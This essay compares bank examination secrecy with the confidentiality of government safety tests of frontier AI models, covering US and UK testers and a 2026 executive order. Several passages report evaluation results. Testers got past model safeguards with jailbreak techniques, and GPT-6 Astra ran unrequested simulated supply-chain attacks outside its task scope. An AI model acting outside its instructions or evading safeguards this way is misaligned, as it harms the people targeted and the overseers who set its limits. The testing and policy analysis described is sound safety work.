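# Bank examination secrecy as a model for the confidentiality of government AI safety tests

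## How bank examination secrecy works and why it exists

Bank examination secrecy is the body of law that keeps the findings of government bank examiners confidential. In the United States, examiners from federal and state agencies read a bank's internal records, question its staff and write a report on its condition. The agency does not normally publish the report, and the law bars the bank from publishing it.

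Governments now face a similar decision about who may read the findings of AI safety tests. Public testing bodies in the United States and Britain examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, before their developers release them. Bank examination is a natural precedent because officials there have had much longer to work out an answer and critics to find fault with it.

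The secrecy covers bank supervision, which differs from regulation, the rules that apply to banks in general. In *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, the historians Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025) describe supervision as a continuing exchange between officials and bankers over who carries which financial risks. In their account, supervisors do more than check whether a bank has obeyed the rules, and they use a great deal of judgment. Congress has left that judgment to supervisors for over 160 years, they write, and supervisors have exercised it "mostly in secret".

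### What examiners see and what they write

Three federal agencies conduct most bank examinations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and examines most of the remaining state-chartered banks, often jointly with state officials. Examiners come on site every 12 months, or every 18 for banks that qualify. According to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*, a change to the eligibility rules may exempt nearly 200 banks from annual visits.

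A bank examination can cover almost any subject. The statute for national banks directs the examiner to look into all the affairs of a bank and its affiliates, and to question officers under oath where necessary. In practice, examiners review loan files, employee benefit plans, and bonds that may be sound investments but illegal for a bank to hold.

In *Statement of Margaret E. Tahyar*, her testimony to a House subcommittee, Tahyar (2025) said that examiners in the early twentieth century looked mainly at the quantity of a bank's reserves and the duration of its loans. Today they also assess compliance with consumer law, internal controls and the quality of management. Tahyar is a lawyer who represents financial institutions, and she was arguing for reform, but the shift matters for secrecy. An examiner's opinion that the chief executive is not up to the job is harder for outsiders to check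 than a reserve ratio, and it can do a good deal of damage if it is wrong.

The examiners put their conclusions in a report of examination and give the bank a supervisory rating. The main rating is CAMELS, an acronym for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each component and the bank as a whole get a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Regulators have been narrowing what counts toward ratings. In December 2026 they finalized changes to a key rating system, which *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks* (Hill, 2026) described as one more step to play down nonfinancial considerations.

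Examiners also issue findings that the bank has to act on, usually called "matters requiring attention" (MRAs). The Federal Reserve and the OCC have also used a more urgent grade, "matters requiring immediate attention", and the FDIC has addressed its findings to the board of directors. Tahyar stresses that these are demands, despite their polite wording.

A rule that took effect on November 2, 2026 narrowed the grounds on which OCC and FDIC examiners may issue an MRA. According to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026), they may now issue one only for a violation of banking law, or for imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm to the bank or a material loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners record lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which do not require the bank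 to act.

### The path of one report

When examiners inspect a bank that the Federal Reserve supervises, most of the information they hold is secret before they start writing their report. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), part 261 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (12 CFR 261), define confidential supervisory information (CSI) as nonpublic information that falls under Exemption 8, the bank examination clause of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). CSI includes whatever officials create or obtain in supervising, investigating or disciplining a bank, such as examination reports, supervisory assessments and supervisory letters. The definition is very broad because it also covers "any information derived from or related to such information".

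The definition covers content as well as documents. If the bank's own board minutes repeat an examiner's criticism, that part of the minutes is CSI. Papers that the bank wrote for its own purposes and that reveal nothing about the examination are not CSI in the bank's hands. The bank may publish an ordinary loan file, subject to its customers' privacy, but the examiners' copy of the same file is CSI.

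While the report is still a draft, only officials who need it for their work may see it. The OCC has a parallel rule for its current and former employees in 12 CFR part 4. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agencies promised to limit the sending and storing of highly sensitive examination data, to use on-site review instead where they can, and to tell banks within 72 hours if someone compromises their data.

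The bank receives the report but does not own it. Under section 261.20 of the Federal Reserve rules, CSI "remains the property of the Board", and nobody who holds it may disclose it or use it for an unauthorized purpose without prior written permission from the Board's General Counsel. The other two agencies claim ownership in nearly the same words. A bank therefore may not advertise even the best possible rating, or publish a clean report to rebut a newspaper that wrongly describes it as failing.

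Government ownership of examination reports also explains the penalty for leaking them. The OCC warns in section 4.37 that anyone who discloses its information without authority may face the penalties in 18 U.S.C. 641, the federal criminal statute on theft of government property. This includes a banker who leaks a report on his own bank.

Inside the bank, the report can travel fairly freely. Under the Federal Reserve's rules it may go to directors, officers and employees, and to their counterparts at affiliated companies, when business requires it. Outside lawyers and auditors may read it for their work. Other contractors may do so under a written agreement, and the bank must keep a list of what it has shown them. The three agencies differ on some of this:

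| | Federal Reserve, 12 CFR 261 | OCC, 12 CFR part 4 | FDIC, 12 CFR 309 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | "remains the property of the Board" | "is the property of the Comptroller" | copies "remain the property of the Corporation" |
| Whom the bank may show without asking | Directors, officers and employees, including those of affiliates; lawyers and auditors; contractors under written agreement | Directors, officers and employees; lawyers and auditors; consultants under written agreement | A parent company or majority shareholder, on conditions |
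| What anyone else must show | "Substantial need" that outweighs confidentiality | For a lawsuit, a need that outweighs the public interest in confidentiality | "Good cause" |

The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (1995) illustrates how strictly the agencies guard examination reports. It lets a bank send its report to a shareholder who owns more than half of the bank, but only after the board passes a resolution that gives the shareholder's name and address. The board must renew the resolution at least once a year, and the minutes of the next board meeting after a report is sent must record who received which report and when.

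Federal Reserve officials may share the report with the OCC, the FDIC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau or a state banking agency for a legitimate supervisory purpose, even if that agency has not asked for it. But the bank needs the agreement of its contact at the Reserve Bank before it shows any of these agencies an internal document that contains CSI.

Government bodies outside banking generally have to write to the General Counsel to request examination information. A police force or a foreign ministry must state its legal purpose, explain why it cannot get the information from the bank or elsewhere, and promise not to pass it on.

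Private parties in a lawsuit face a stricter version of the same procedure. They must describe the specific material they want, show that it is relevant and that no other source will do, and commit to seeking a protective order, for which the OCC publishes a model. Parties file documents containing the material in sealed envelopes and, at the end of the case, certify that they have destroyed their copies. An OCC employee who receives a subpoena but lacks the agency's approval to comply must appear if necessary and "respectfully decline" to hand anything over.

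Depositors, small shareholders, rival banks, journalists and academics have no right to read the report. Members of Congress cannot get it from the bank. Tahyar told the House subcommittee that a bank risks criminal charges if it even tells a congressional committee that a supervisory action has taken place. She added that even the Treasury Secretary has limited access to supervisory information. Securities law requires companies to disclose a great deal to investors, and she considers the tension between that law and bank examination secrecy unresolved.

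A bank can contest the findings only inside the agency, and banks rarely do. Between January 2007 and 2020, the FDIC conducted 111,516 examinations and received 50 appeals, according to figures Tahyar took from a former FDIC chairman. Appeals might be rare because examiners are nearly always right or because banks don't want to annoy them, but nobody outside the system can read enough reports to tell.

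The report stays confidential after it is filed. The OCC's definition of confidential information covers information about banks that no longer operate, so a bank's failure does not by itself make its records public. The rules may loosen somewhat. In summer 2026 the FDIC proposed lifting most restrictions on material more than 25 years old, and both agencies proposed letting banks share CSI with more parties without asking first, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

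These restrictions bind the bank far more tightly than they bind the agency. The Federal Reserve may disclose information at its discretion, the OCC may release its information to anyone when the Comptroller thinks it appropriate, and the FDIC may do so for good cause. State agencies can have similar powers. In 2017 New York's financial regulator published its confidential ratings of the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ just as the bank was moving to OCC supervision. Tahyar calls this imbalance "asymmetric information warfare", a phrase that reflects the banks' perspective, though the text of the rules does contain the imbalance.

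### What Exemption 8 adds

Agency rules stop the people who hold a report from passing it on. When a member of the public asks the agency for the report, FOIA applies. This 1966 statute opens federal records to anyone who requests them, with nine exemptions. Exemption 8 covers matters "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports prepared by ..." an agency that regulates or supervises financial institutions.

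The clause allows agencies to withhold records but does not require them to, as the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, pointed out in *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act* (1995). FOIA would therefore not stop an agency that wanted to publish. The clause is also broad, because the words "related to" cover much more than the report itself. The Conference observed that they give banks and their regulators "an unusual level of protection."

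Courts normally read FOIA exemptions narrowly, because the statute's purpose is disclosure, but they read Exemption 8 broadly. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 8* (2022), a chapter of its guide to the statute, collects rulings that Congress meant the clause to be "very broadly construed". The Federal Reserve's rules provide a modest check, since the Board withholds a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. How much this check limits secrecy depends on which interests the exemption protects, and the leading authority on that is a case about misleading loan paperwork.

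### The two purposes: Consumers Union v. Heimann

In late 1974 the OCC's regional office in New England began a pilot survey of whether national banks there were obeying the Truth in Lending Act, a 1968 law that requires lenders to tell borrowers clearly what credit will cost. An examiner first questioned bank staff in person, then turned his questions into a questionnaire, which went to 27 of the region's 186 national banks. The survey found substantial noncompliance. The OCC published the general results but not the names of the banks.

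Consumers Union, a nonprofit that advises consumers, asked for the documents in May 1976, but not for customers' names or the details of their loans. The Comptroller refused, and the nonprofit sued. It had a good argument. Congress wrote Exemption 8 in 1966 to protect the solvency of banks, and consumer-law examinations did not exist until 1968 at the earliest. Telling the public that a bank had botched its loan disclosures would not make anyone doubt that the bank could repay its depositors, so the nonprofit argued that the exemption should not apply.

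The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. John G. Heimann* (1978), which appears to have been the first appellate ruling on what the exemption means. Judge Tamm, writing for the court, held that the words of the statute plainly covered the documents. He then found two purposes for the clause in its history.

The primary purpose was to prevent bank runs, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money and can ruin even a sound bank. Examination reports contain "frank evaluations", and Congress feared that publishing them would alarm the public needlessly. In 1964, a lawyer for the Comptroller told senators that an "unsophisticated public" might misunderstand the detail. The secondary purpose was to protect the relationship between banks and their examiners. Tamm described a concern that "banks would cooperate less than fully with federal authorities"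 if rivals and the public could read the details.

Fear of a run is a good reason to hide a rating of 5, but a much weaker reason to hide which banks misinformed their borrowers. Tamm answered that publishing any type of examination report could lead to the same result, but gave no example. The cooperation argument applies to every finding, because a banker may dislike seeing any of them in print. Much of the secrecy about matters other than solvency therefore depends on the secondary purpose, cooperation.

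Chief Judge Wright voted with the majority but disagreed with much of its reasoning. He thought the legislative history was too thin to show what Congress had wanted. He did accept that Congress had defined the exemption by "the nature and source of material" rather than by the harm publication would do. Such a categorical rule is easy to apply, and he suspected that Congress might have chosen it deliberately, knowing it would cover harmless documents too. He also did not want judges deciding, document by document, what might start a bank run.

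He bluntly criticized the policy, saying that withholding information for fear that the public will misread it fits poorly with the idea behind FOIA. He considered the long tradition of confidentiality irrelevant. He gave the cooperation argument "very limited force" because examiners can compel answers, and he warned that too much concern for good relations with the regulated can defeat the purpose of regulating them. He also suspected that hiding the names of offending banks was slowing compliance with the lending law. Both judges told Consumers Union to seek a remedy from Congress, but the wording of Exemption 8 has not changed.

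Tahyar says that secrecy has expanded "far beyond its original goal" of preventing runs in the days before deposit insurance. She has a point about the expansion, but federal deposit insurance dates from the 1930s, and most small depositors had been covered for three decades when Congress accepted the argument about runs.

### What the public learns anyway

Despite this secrecy, the public can learn a good deal about banks. Banks file quarterly financial reports, known as call reports, which show their assets, bad loans and earnings and which anyone can read. Agencies must generally publish their final enforcement orders, and Federal Reserve rules exclude those orders from the definition of CSI. The Federal Reserve also publishes each large bank's results in its annual stress tests, which estimate losses in a hypothetical recession, and the Federal Reserve (2026) has adopted amendments meant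 to make that program more transparent. Reports on how well a bank serves its local community, which examiners write under the Community Reinvestment Act, have a public section. Regulators release other examination ratings only in aggregate. One such summary showed that examiners rated two-thirds of large institutions less than satisfactory in the first half of 2024, but it did not identify them.

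Whether this arrangement suits government tests of AI models depends on whether secrecy makes developers more candid with the testers, whether legislators and the public can hold the testers to account without seeing the findings, what officials should release after an incident, and how closely an AI developer resembles a bank.

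## What governments disclose about their tests of frontier AI models

Two public bodies do most of the known government testing of frontier models. The American body is a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the government's science and technology department.

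Neither tester has the legal powers of a bank examiner. A national bank must give examiners access to its records, whereas AI developers give the testers access by agreement. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

### What testers do with an unreleased model

A test begins when a developer gives officials access to a model. This often happens before public release, and is then called pre-deployment testing. The fullest official description is in NIST's announcement of May 5, 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Under its agreements, CAISI evaluates models before release, assesses them again afterwards and does other research with the developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased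 models.

According to the announcement, developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, the measures that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. These include training that makes the model refuse and separate filters that block certain requests. If a tester asks the ordinary version of a model to write code that breaks into a hospital network and it refuses, the tester learns something about the safeguards but almost nothing about whether the model could have written the code. Testers can find that out with a version that does not refuse, which matters because criminals may find a way around the safeguards. They can then attack the safeguarded version to see how well it holds up.

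CAISI mainly tests for risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government, gives regular feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Officials can presumably use these environments to ask models questions whose answers are state secrets, in which case they could not tell the developer everything they learn.

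The developer does benefit from the testing. NIST listed information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements. The public knows of an example because OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, chose to describe it in a September 2025 post about its work with the two institutes. CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take over the computer session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day of the report.

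### The public reports of 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, pointed out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The institute published some results anyway.

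In November 2024 the American and British institutes issued a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they issued another on OpenAI's o1. Each report named the model, described tests of its abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development, and compared its performance with that of other models. The Claude report also covered the model's built-in safeguards, which the American testers got past in most cases using techniques that were already public. Both reports on this pre-deployment testing came out after the developers had released the models, so customers got more information than they would otherwise have had, but no advance warning.

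Under the Trump administration, CAISI's public reports focused on Chinese competitors. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the comparison. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, written after the reports had stopped, credited the center with a leading role in showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones.

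These reports are weak evidence about how publication works with a cooperative developer. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI did not need the company's permission and had no relationship with it to protect. The 2024 reports are better evidence, but there were only two. Even counting the reports on Chinese models, CAISI published on only a small share of its 40-odd evaluations. It was already sharing most of its findings only with government and the companies concerned before anyone told it to stop publishing.

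### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware described all five as major American developers that now gave the government early access. The announcement summarized the agreements but omitted the terms that would determine who may publish what.

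The announcement disappeared from the US government website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported on May 11 that the link led to a message reading "Sorry, we cannot find that page", and later to CAISI's site. In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, quoted people familiar with the matter as saying that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order.

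Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as it always had after the page was removed. The page contained the government's own statement that developers hand over models without safeguards. Copies of that statement survive elsewhere.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It sets up a review of powerful models separate from CAISI's agreements. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to design the review.

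Section 3(a) of the order tells officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic intelligence, decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials. The order allows officials to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not mention sharing them with Congress, customers or the public.

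Under the voluntary framework described in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered one, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose "trusted partners". These organizations receive the model early, partly so they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public. Press reports often describe this instead as 30 days before public release.

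The same paragraph makes the government's access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". Since this clause qualifies what the government receives, it most naturally reads as a restraint on officials, to protect the developer from theft, leaks and misuse of its model. It does not mention the findings. The order leaves open who owns an assessment, whether the developer may quote it, and when, if ever, the secrecy ends.

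Bank law settles the first two of these questions by making the agency the owner of the report and barring the bank from disclosing it without permission. The executive order itself contains no such prohibition for developers. The rules that officials and developers follow are in the framework, which the administration has not published.

Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authority to require a license or permit for releasing a model. Under Section 5(c), the order also gives no one a right to enforce it against the government in court, so a developer that believed officials had mishandled its secrets would have to sue under some other law.

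The order is also narrower than CAISI's testing. The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model could have worrying biological capabilities without becoming a covered frontier model. CAISI's agreements include biological and chemical risks, but CAISI was about to stop publishing reports.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The order contains no such instruction, and it names the Commerce Department, through NIST, among the bodies that officials must consult. The halt was an administrative decision, and no law required CAISI to publish its assessments.

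According to the same report, some officials saw the move as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model evaluation. OpenAI was urging the administration to preserve CAISI's power. This is some evidence that at least one tested company was content to keep working with the center that had published on its models, although OpenAI could support CAISI without supporting publication.

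The stated reason for the halt was temporary, but the halt has outlasted the main task it was tied to, a framework that officials finished by early August. On November 8 the Associated Press reported, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the center had stopped publishing its research, that it had no permanent leader, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

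In June the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Transformer reported that CAISI appeared to have tested the models days earlier, although its results seem to have had little influence on the decision. The public had no CAISI report to help it judge whether the controls were justified.

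### The White House testing framework

On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The administration does not plan to publish it. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would get the details, and that companies not invited to the meeting still did not know them. Some of the uninvited companies may one day build a model that qualifies under the framework.

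Reporters have pieced together part of the contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government would keep the models in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review. These sound like the protections called for in the order's confidentiality clause. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* added that the framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download. It also relayed a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented jointly on a draft and won a concession that the government would not interfere when developers try out different versions of a model during development.

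So the largest developers had a chance to shape rules that their smaller competitors could not read. Banks also comment on the rules that govern their examinations, but the agencies publish those rules, including the ones on secrecy. The threshold for a covered frontier model is secret, whereas a newcomer to banking can look up the CAMELS scale and what each score means, even though it cannot see a rival's examination report.

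### What is classified, what is unpublished and what is optional

The benchmark is the clearest case of secrecy. The order requires a classified process, so people without a security clearance presumably can't see the tests or the scores that would reveal them. Campus Technology wrote that this secrecy might be partly unavoidable, because detailed tests of offensive skill could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems.

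The order did not require officials to classify or publish the framework, and for some weeks the administration seemed to simply prefer keeping it private. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework includes, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. When critics objected, a White House spokesperson replied that the government would not share material with everybody merely because it was unclassified. The remark, quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, suggests that at least some of the withheld material was unclassified.

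Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under FOIA for records on the government's framework for reviewing AI models before release (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy, 2026). By the end of October the government had refused to produce them, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The details come from *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account of the government's letter and its index of the withheld records by Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site.

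The government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. Another 28 are messages to AI developers about which trusted partners may have early access to a model. The last is a draft of an executive order.

The government cited three FOIA exemptions for the framework. Exemption 1 protects classified national security information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute makes confidential, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations and legal advice. For the messages about trusted partners, the government cited Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, instead of Exemption 5 because the names came from developers' customer lists.

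Exemption 8 does not apply, since these are not bank examination records. Without such a blanket rule, the government has to justify secrecy record by record and on several grounds at once. A court could reject one of these grounds and accept another, so the government's claim is easier to contest than a bank regulator's, at least in theory. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the claim by early November.

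The claim to Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with what happened in August. If the seven pages were already classified when officials went through them with a roomful of company representatives, everyone present should have had a clearance. If officials classified them later, the public does not know why. The remark about unclassified material may instead have been about other documents.

The administration and the companies don't have to release the results of a review, or even say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, a report from September 2026. A developer can skip the review without telling its customers. It can also release a model that received a poor assessment, because the order creates no power to stop it. The government has other means of pressure, which it used on Anthropic in June.

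Companies sometimes volunteer that they took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that his company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Neither statement included the testers' findings. Campus Technology observed that customers will not know which tests the government performed, what counted as a pass or how one model compares with another.

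In banking, the agency and the bank both keep examinations confidential, and only the agency may choose to disclose them. In the United States since June 2026, the agency has said nothing publicly about the AI models it reviews, while developers have apparently been free to mention the reviews when they like. The public therefore hears about government tests mainly from the companies whose models were tested, which have an obvious reason to mention good results first.

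### How UK AISI publishes

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access and lacks direct regulatory powers, but it has continued to publish. It is much larger than CAISI, with almost six times the funding according to Transformer and about eight times according to the Associated Press. The estimates differ largely because Transformer counted a temporary loan as part of CAISI's budget.

In April 2026 UK AISI published an evaluation of the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had just announced. The testers had built a simulated corporate network and asked the model to take it over, which requires a chain of 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI cautioned that the result did not show that the model could take over a well-protected company's network, because the simulation had no human defenders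 working to stop the attack.

On September 28 it published findings on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release on September 3. This time the testers looked at whether the model stayed within its instructions, using a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 percent of runs. All the attacks were simulated, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

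A developer might be expected to want the Astra finding kept private. It concerns a named flagship model, compares that model unfavorably with its predecessor, and was possible only because OpenAI had given the testers a version that the public cannot use. OpenAI's deal with the institute evidently allowed publication.

The reports are still selective. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, which the UK government published in February 2024, sets out UK AISI's policy. The institute keeps the details of its methods confidential because a developer that knew them could prepare its model for the test. It aims to publish selected results, but withholds proprietary, sensitive and national security information. In practice, the reports give headline scores and an outline of the test, but omit the tasks and any instructions that would let someone repeat a successful attack.

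The policy also lets the institute choose which results to publish, and it sets no deadline. Outsiders can't tell whether a model without a report passed its tests, failed them or was never tested. The institute does not declare any model safe, so it has no single overall score for a model equivalent to a bank's CAMELS rating. Publishing a score on one simulated attack is a smaller step than publishing a bank's rating would be, because the score is not a verdict on the company.

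Some British findings also become public through system cards, the safety reports that developers usually publish with new models. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. It took this as a sign that UK AISI was better at the work. That may be right, given the difference in budgets, but the developers write the cards, and CAISI may have found problems that they did not credit to it or agreed not to mention.

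The British arrangement has the same weakness the American one had before June 2026, because publication is a policy of the institute and the ministers above it. The government could change that policy as quickly as the White House changed CAISI's practice.

### Who sees what

The laws of the European Union and the US states, by contrast, rely mainly on what developers report about their own models, though the EU's AI Act also allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate models itself. The table compares these arrangements with the US federal and British ones as of autumn 2026.

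| Jurisdiction | Who sees the full findings | Who sees a summary | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 to June 2026 | CAISI and other agencies that joined the tests; the developer, at least in part | No fixed group | Reports on a few named models, at the center's choice |
| United States, since June 2026 | Officials who take part in the review; developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Unknown, because the framework is secret | No CAISI reports; whatever developers choose to say |
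| United Kingdom | UK AISI; the developer, at least in part | Other parts of government, as needed | Reports on selected named models, without detailed methods; some findings in system cards |
| European Union | The AI Office, under a duty of confidentiality | No fixed group | No routine reports of official tests; some summaries by developers |
| California and New York | Neither state runs a pre-deployment testing program | In California, the state emergency office receives summaries of some of the developers' own risk assessments | Developers' own safety documents |

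## The arguments for secrecy and for publication

US officials have said far less in defense of secrecy than critics have said against it. The news site Semafor asked the White House why it was keeping its testing framework private and got no answer, as it reported in *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. A fair account of the case for secrecy therefore has to draw on what bank regulators have said about banks, what officials have said about AI security in general, and what outsiders have argued on the government's behalf.

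The dispute covers both the rules of a testing program and its findings. The rules determine which models officials test, what they look for and who takes part. The findings are officials' conclusions about a particular model. A good reason to keep findings secret may not be a good reason to keep the rules secret. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the public dispute was mostly about the rules, because the White House had just declined to publish them.

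### The case for secrecy

1. Findings tell attackers what a model can do and how testers got past its safeguards.
2. Developers hand over their models voluntarily, and they will hand over less if they expect to read the results in a newspaper.
3. Early results are tentative, and the public will misread them.
4. Officials write more frankly when only the developer and other officials will read the report.
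5. Confidential tests therefore find more problems and lead to more repairs, which makes the public safer than publication would.

According to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, the administration's best argument for secrecy is the danger from attackers, although the administration has not made it publicly. A published framework would show a capable adversary "what is checked and what is not". For example, if a hostile intelligence service learned that the tests covered break-ins to office networks but not attacks on a power station's controls, it would know where to look for abilities that nobody had examined. Published findings can help attackers more directly, since they can follow a report on how testers got a model to stop refusing harmful requests until the developer closes the gap.

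A Semafor columnist gave a different security reason for secrecy. He argued that private companies know much more about AI safety than the government does, and that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming. That could help with offensive and defensive cyber operations, which a state would want to keep private anyway. This argument is about national advantage, so it would justify secrecy even if secrecy did not make models safer.

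White House officials have come close to making these arguments. On August 4, the day staff went through the framework with companies, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross spoke at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that there were "obviously specific security concerns" and that industry had been "very sensitive to this as well". He did not say what the concerns were. He was mainly arguing against regulation, which he said would be obsolete within 48 hours of its adoption, and for a flexible structure in which industry and government share information. A government that has given up compulsion needs companies to talk to it willingly, so his position fits the second step of the case, but this connection is an inference.

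Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who refused to "broadcast" unclassified material. The official claimed a right to choose what to publish but gave no reason for the choice.

The argument that secrecy protects trust between supervisors and the companies they examine is easier to find in banking, where the D.C. Circuit identified it as the second purpose of Exemption 8. In an essay on applying bank and nuclear supervision to AI, Bennett writes that promising confidentiality is one of the most important ways supervisors secure cooperation, because what companies share is often commercially or legally sensitive.

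Bennett also explains why willing cooperation matters even to supervisors who can demand any document. A team of a few dozen people can't read everything a large company produces, so it depends on the company to collect and sort the material. The company's staff can also avoid leaving a record by talking in person. Supervisors and companies expect to deal with each other for years, so each has reason not to make the other's work harder.

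AI testers in the United States and Britain rely on cooperation much more than bank supervisors do. A bank supervisor can reward a forthcoming bank with lighter scrutiny or punish an evasive one with a deeper investigation. CAISI can't do either, but it can offer developers skilled testing, early warning of flaws and confidentiality. Without the confidentiality, a developer might decide that the other benefits were not worth the trouble.

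Developers have not made this argument in public. Reporters have described only one request from the joint comments of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the draft framework, and it did not concern secrecy. All three companies declined to comment before the August meeting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had been frustrated by inconsistent reviews and hoped the framework would make them more consistent. Published rules would probably address this complaint about unpredictable officials better than secret ones. The companies may well have asked for confidentiality in private, as the order's clause on nondisclosure and intellectual property would suggest.

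In 1964 the Comptroller's lawyer raised with senators the fear that the public would misread bank examination results. AI test results are also easy to misread. A reader who missed UK AISI's caveat that nobody was defending its simulated corporate network could conclude that Claude Mythos Preview can take over any company's network. Readers could just as easily underestimate a model that failed a test only because the testers had too little time or skill to bring out what it can do.

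The argument that secrecy allows frankness also has a precedent in the Consumers Union ruling. Officials who know that a report will be public have reason to remove whatever the evidence does not fully support. A tester might write to a developer, "We think your filter fails on requests in other languages, but we tried only twenty." An engineer could use that warning immediately, but a press office would probably delete it from a public report.

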